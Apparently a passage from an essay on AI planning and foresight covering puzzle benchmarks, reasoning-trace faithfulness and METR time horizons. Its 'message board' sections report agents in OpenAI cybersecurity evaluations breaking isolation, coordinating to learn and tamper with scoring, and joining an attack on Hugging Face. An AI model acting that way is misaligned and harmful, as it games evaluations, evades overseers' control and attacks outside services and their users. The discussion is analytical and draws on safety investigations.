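|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra | 100% | 8.3 | 26.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 9.7 | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 13.0 | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 30.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 28.4 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 19.1 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 19.8 | 0.8% |

Each of the three strongest models made 960 attempts without an illegal move. They also solved all 80 harder boards, which needed 50 or 60 moves, although Astra's solutions averaged 71 moves more than necessary. Monti (2026), in *SokoBench*, found that models did worse on simplified Sokoban once a solution took more than 25 moves, and suggested that they accumulated errors they couldn't recover from. Whatever caused that decline, the best models can now solve sliding puzzles that need plans of that length.

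The weaker models failed in a new way. They rarely made illegal moves, and most of their failed plans were legal sequences of moves that stopped short of the goal.

Part of the improvement comes from easier boards. To be certain of the shortest solution, Cheng and Ling kept only boards solvable by moving a tile closer to its place at every step. Random puzzles often require moving a tile away from its place first. Haiku 4.5, a small model released a month before the first study appeared, solved 56% of the new boards, while a much larger model from the same period had solved 2% of the old ones.

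Still, some solutions included moves that took a tile farther from its place. Every move on these boards takes one tile either a step nearer to its place or a step farther away, so a solution with eight extra moves contains four in the wrong direction and four to make up for them. The models recovered from detours but were much worse at avoiding them, even though the prompt asked for a shortest solution.

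### Whether a reasoning trace shows how the model planned

The reasoning trace is the natural place to look for how the models solve these problems, though Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling it reasoning.

Their main evidence comes from mazes. They trained transformers on examples that each contained a maze, a record of how the standard search program A* had explored it, and the path it had found. When a trained model wrote its own record for a new maze, they could check whether A* would have searched that way and whether the search led to the path the model gave. Valid searches and correct paths were only loosely connected, and a model often gave a correct path after an invalid search.

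Models trained on mazes paired with records from other mazes found paths at least as well as models trained on the correct records. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and mismatched records, which suggests that the models benefited from a consistent pattern and not from the records' content. Reinforcement learning then improved the paths without making the searches any more valid.

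The group obtained a similar result with ordinary language models that answered questions. Models trained on incorrect intermediate steps followed by correct answers outperformed those trained on correct steps.

A longer reasoning trace does not mean that the problem was harder for the model. A transformer trained on complicated mazes sometimes wrote very long traces for a grid with no walls, and still failed to find a path across it. Kambhampati and colleagues suspect that the extra text works like an addition to the prompt that happens to make the right answer more likely, whether or not the text makes sense to a person.

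In one of their experiments, people who saw a trace or a summary of it became more likely to accept the model's answer, even when it was wrong.

The maze experiments show that a trace can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. They don't show that the traces of leading models are meaningless, because the maze models learned to imitate records they were given, whereas leading models develop much of their own style of trace during training that rewards correct answers. Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that traces need not have an interpretable meaning, and that any meaning they do have may be a coincidence.

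### Evidence that the written steps matter

Another kind of experiment changes the model's reasoning trace while the model is using it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the written steps don't matter, the model should still get the right answer.

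On school arithmetic, the version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights followed the false step to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases, but on a set of harder reasoning tasks it did so in 40.9%. Altering a number in long arithmetic problems led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, so the kind of error doesn't explain the difference. The model could therefore ignore its written steps when the question was easy, but depended on them when it was hard.

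The models were small and none of the tasks was a planning problem, but the pattern fits the theoretical results on tracking a ball through a long series of swaps. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers at New York University found in 2024 that rows of dots could sometimes replace a readable trace. Dots may let a network do more computation, but identical dots can't record the ball's position.

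Other findings show that much of a model's written reasoning is unnecessary. Quanta also describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the steps that open models wrote for maths questions had minimal effect on the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that models keep writing out their reasoning after a probe can read a confident answer from their internal activity.

*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a middle position that fits most of this evidence. It argues that the tokens of a trace help produce the answer, and that people can sometimes read them as steps toward it, but that they don't faithfully explain the computation. Similarly, a commuter's note that reads "17:40, umbrella, car" helps her get home dry, but a stranger would learn very little from it about how she decided.

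Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects the criticism more completely. He told Quanta that the company's model reasons as a human would, and that anyone can read the trace behind its May 2026 solution to a famous geometry problem. But OpenAI published only a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders can't check his claim against the original trace. He is more convincing when he says that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have the weakness behind an earlier set of negative results from Apple, because the sliding puzzles show how quickly such results can become outdated.

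### What the dispute means for planning

The dispute does not affect the scores, because VAL checks only the plan, not the trace the model wrote before it. Kambhampati accepts that the models work but objects to the usual explanation of why they do.

Kambhampati told Quanta that his working hypothesis is still a form of approximate retrieval, in which a reasoning model has absorbed so many examples of worked steps that it can combine them into a plausible sequence. This is broader than his earlier idea that models retrieve plans, and harder to refute. Gemini's success on new problems with scrambled names is strong evidence against the retrieval of whole plans, but much weaker evidence against the retrieval of steps, because people also build new plans out of familiar steps. The hypothesis matters if it predicts where models will fail. To keep it distinct from planning, he would have to name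 problems that a planner could solve and a retriever couldn't, and the ones he used to name had unfamiliar words, like those Gemini solved.

The dispute also affects some of the evidence about Gemini, because Corrêa and colleagues relied on its traces to decide which scrambled domains it had recognised. If traces are unreliable, Gemini may have recognised the other four as well without writing it down. Kambhampati and colleagues add that Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't release its models' actual traces, in which case Corrêa's team may have been reading something closer to a summary. The evidence for the block-stacking strategy is stronger, because anyone can see from the plan itself that all the blocks went to the table first.

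## Whether machines carry out long plans and communicate for ends of their own

A sliding puzzle doesn't change while a model works on it, and the model can write out the whole solution at once. But to carry out most plans, such as building a program or running an experiment, someone has to want the result, and has to act, see what happens and revise the plan, perhaps hundreds of times. A defender of the old claim can accept that a machine finds the moves that solve a puzzle, and still deny that it has its own reasons for making them or anything of its own to tell anyone.

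### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by the difficulty of the tasks they can finish, and it measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

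P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the human time and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. For any other success rate *p*, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed on a quarter of six-hour tasks and on 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

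A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long an agent can run alone. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent could run all night and achieve nothing. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so an agent's chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. METR tried a GPT-5 agent, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

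The human times come from people who are new to the work, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. Someone who already knows the project would often be much quicker.

METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR's time horizon is therefore relevant to planning, but it doesn't measure planning directly, because an agent might finish a long task by reacting well to each new fault without ever looking beyond the next one.

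### From minutes to a working week

In January 2026 METR published new estimates for 14 models, using a larger set of 228 tasks. The table gives five of them.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | METR's range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
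| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The longest horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates depend partly on the choice of tasks. Changing the tasks and software raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

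The measurements soon became unreliable because the agents were solving almost every task. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the range ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with the tasks it had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people an estimated eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. If an agent rarely fails, the point where it would fail half the time lies beyond most of the data, and a small change in the fitted curve moves that point a long way.

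*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 16-hour warning concerned the older tasks, but most of the human times for the new ones are also estimates, so "about a week" is a rough figure. Even so, progress has been faster than at least one METR researcher expected. In January the researcher forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and within weeks had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

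These figures bear on LeCun's argument that errors compound. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out each one, as LeCun would have expected. By his formula, an agent with a one-hour horizon gets through each hour's worth of human work without a fatal error half the time, and an agent with a 40-hour horizon would have to do so about 98% of the time. So fatal errors have become far less common in under two years, though the horizon doesn't show whether agents make fewer mistakes or repair more of them.

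### Where long work still fails

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about real work. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own published list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require economising on anything scarce, and very few penalise a mistake. These differences matter particularly for planning. Organising a family holiday, for example, means allowing for what other people will do, a limited amount of money and bookings that can't be reversed.

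Agents have shorter horizons on work inside AI companies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 35% of those that involved launching one.

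Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such data to estimate the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while the METR trend would suggest tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from measuring task length by different people's working times. A company's own researchers know their projects, and Naam says that an expert in a field may be up to ten times faster than the general programmers whose times METR reflects. A tenfold difference in speed would still leave about a threefold gap at OpenAI, but that is less than two doublings, and a doubling on METR's tasks currently takes under four months.

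Agents do worst on tasks where nobody can say in advance what a good result is. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its staff as part of its November update, and that the staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on tasks from its own employees' work, and that none met its standard for an employee.

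Research needs this kind of judgement at nearly every stage, and another METR test measured how much progress agents make in research for a given amount of money. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models started from an already fast version and could each spend up to $10,000 improving it. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. METR estimates very roughly that people spend $2,500 for each 1% gain, so they would gain about 4% for $10,000. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable, though many weren't very original.

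Agents can keep a large engineering job on track, so lack of endurance doesn't explain these failures well. They have more trouble setting a goal than finding steps toward it, and they also have trouble recognising whether what they tried has worked.

That supports only a modest claim about present machines. Most people couldn't design a useful AI evaluation either, yet they can plan. The weakness is also shrinking. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. After an 11-week study of Anthropic, METR found that AI was speeding up research there mainly by assisting people, but it also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

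### The message board

In all of these tests, people set the task and read the answer. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations began writing to one another, although nobody had asked them to and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

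In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) traces the board to a single agent, which posted the first message on July 8 after concluding that it could not solve its task legitimately. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. The board accumulated about 70,000 messages and files over the following days, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

The agents shared the aim of getting credit for their tasks without solving them in the intended way. They set up joint projects that lasted for days. The agent that started the board handed its work to another agent with the same task but a larger budget, and that agent later directed a significant share of the effort. Some agents agreed to end their own runs early so that the "collective" could learn how the scoring worked.

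The agents' messages are much stronger evidence of communication than a chat with a user, because they gave their readers new information and the readers then acted differently. GPT-5 instances playing a description game had shown little sign of adapting their words to a particular partner, but these agents passed on unfinished work, recruited one another and built on each other's results. They were communicating on any account that defines communication as successful coordination.

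Grice also requires the writer to intend that the reader recognise what the writer is trying to do. The recruitment of volunteers comes close to meeting this requirement. Information about the scoring would not by itself lead an agent to end its run. An agent that did so because another had asked was responding to a request, so it treated the message as an attempt to get it to do something. It is harder to establish whether the agent that wrote the request counted on this, because a model trained on human forums could write a persuasive appeal without representing its reader.

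Some agents reasoned about what others were trying to do, and at least two did not simply go along with the group. In comments on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong, readers quote an agent that worked out what another was probably attempting and decided, "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it." The readers also note that an agent that played a leading part in the attack vetoed a proposal to deceive people.

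The investigators read the agents' raw reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, but a reasoning trace does not necessarily show how a model reached its decision. A better test would change what an agent appeared to believe about its readers and see whether its messages changed. The investigators could not run this test on the model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. They also relied heavily on another OpenAI model to analyse the transcripts. That model had played a small part in the incident, and they found that its accounts tended to be too sympathetic.

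### Whether the agents looked ahead

A mistake the agents made in the joint projects also provides evidence about planning. They had read the published description of the test and inferred that the scoring program would reject an answer if they had obviously cheated to get it. They spent much of their effort on this problem, but Greenblatt reports that the inference was wrong.

The penalty did not exist, so the agents were responding to a future they had inferred from a text. Nothing in their surroundings could have triggered this behaviour the way the first drops of rain lead someone to open an umbrella. Suddendorf and Corballis look for action that solves a problem the organism does not face yet, and these agents were working on a problem they would never face.

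Suddendorf and Corballis also require an observer to rule out learned habits, and the evidence on this point is weaker. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If training rewarded agents that did so, posting on a board in July may have been a habit rather than a solution to a new problem. Nearly all the investigators' data came from one week, so they could not trace how the behaviour began.

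Habit is a less convincing explanation of the details. Past rewards could make an agent likely to look for a message board, but it could not learn from them which agent had enough budget left to continue its work. To work that out, the agents had to combine facts about the present case, as people do when they plan.

### Whether the aims were their own

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to find out how the scoring worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They came up with the means themselves, but their goal was still the pass mark that the evaluation had asked them to get.

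People choose means in the same way. A clerk who has to file a report by noon may decide to skip lunch without being told to. Lovelace thought a machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do, and the message board is a clear counterexample. But the clerk also has ends that no employer gave her, and the objection is that agents have no ends of their own.

The agents that ended their runs early are the hardest case for this objection, because stopping did not help with their own tasks. They may have come to care about the group, or they may have had little to lose because they expected to fail anyway. Agents believed that the scorer would disqualify any of them that had already seen a forbidden answer, and readers of the full report note that the recruiters appealed to agents that had seen one and to agents that had nearly used up their budgets.

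Neither explanation involves a future of the agent's own. A model's weights do not change while it works, so an agent can carry something from one session to the next only in text or files. If it decides on Monday to send an invoice on Thursday, it will remember only if it writes a note and the scaffolding shows it that note on Thursday. People also rely on diaries and alarms, but a person who forgets an appointment still exists afterwards and can regret missing it. When an agent's run ends, nothing more happens to it unless somebody starts another run from its files, and it is unclear whether that would be the same agent.

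### A Bischof-Köhler test for agents

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, animals cannot act for a need they do not yet feel. An AI agent partway through a long job may save a summary of what it has learned because the text will soon be too long for the model to read. The agent has all the information it needs when it writes the summary, but it will need the summary later, when it no longer has some of that information.

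This case does not meet the test. Suddendorf and Corballis objected that the apes that kept a tool for later presumably wanted grapes the whole time. Similarly, the goal of finishing the job is in the agent's instructions throughout, so the note serves a purpose the agent already has. The note is even weaker evidence if the scaffolding told the agent to save notes or training rewarded it for doing so.

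The test must involve a motive that the agent lacks now but will have later. An experimenter could give an agent an easy job on Monday and a much larger computing budget than the job requires. A document in its files would mention that on Tuesday it will have a different job and too small a budget. Nothing in Monday's instructions would refer to Tuesday or reward saving. If the agent saved some of its budget in several unfamiliar versions of the experiment, it would be preparing for a need it didn't yet have, like a person who buys breakfast on a full stomach and unlike the cebus monkeys, which threw away the biscuits they couldn't eat.

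The shopper is not hungry today, but she already wants to avoid going hungry tomorrow. A critic could object that the agent's motive was already present on Monday, because it acquired Tuesday's goal by reading about the job, but would then have to say the same of her. The agent has nothing that clearly corresponds to hunger on either day, only a budget that is high on Monday and low on Tuesday. So even if it matched her behaviour completely, people would still disagree about whether a low budget is a need.

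The agent that handed its work to one with a larger budget was providing for a later stage that it would not carry out itself. This is closer to making a will, which many people regard as sophisticated planning, than to buying tomorrow's breakfast. The Bischof-Köhler test can't detect this kind of planning, because the future need belongs to somebody else.

### Planning without a stake

One response is that AI agents lack a motive to plan for themselves, not the ability. A travel agent can plan a client's honeymoon, and a solicitor can arrange what happens to a client's estate decades from now, without sharing the client's desires. If a machine will plan well for any goal it is given, its failure to plan for itself shows only that nobody has given it such a goal. People didn't choose their basic goals either. Hunger evolved through natural selection, and employers and families supply many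 of people's other goals.

The opposite response is that planning without a stake in the outcome is not foresight. The travel agent has a stake because her wages and reputation depend on her work, and she knows from experience what it is like to miss a connection. Suddendorf and Corballis describe foresight as imagining one's own future, and Ainslie adds that doing so must matter to the thinker now. On this view, a machine that lists the steps toward a goal but has no stake in whether anyone reaches it lacks foresight, regardless of how long its plan is.

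Both positions can be right, because they are about different abilities. The first refutes the claim that machines cannot plan unless they have needs. STRIPS planned without needs, and as far as anyone can show, so do the agents that finish a week's work. The second is right that this is not foresight in the strict sense, but that is partly a matter of definition. To establish a principled limit, its defender would have to show that no machine could have a stake in anything, which again depends on whether machines can have feelings.

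The second response may be about more than definitions if having a stake is what allows people to judge which goals are worth pursuing and when to abandon one. That would fit the present pattern, in which agents do well when someone else has specified what success is and poorly when they must decide for themselves. It would also mean that agents without needs will remain poor at open-ended work however long their time horizons become. The progress in designing evaluations is slight evidence against that prediction, since Opus 5.5 reached the borderline without being given needs of its own.
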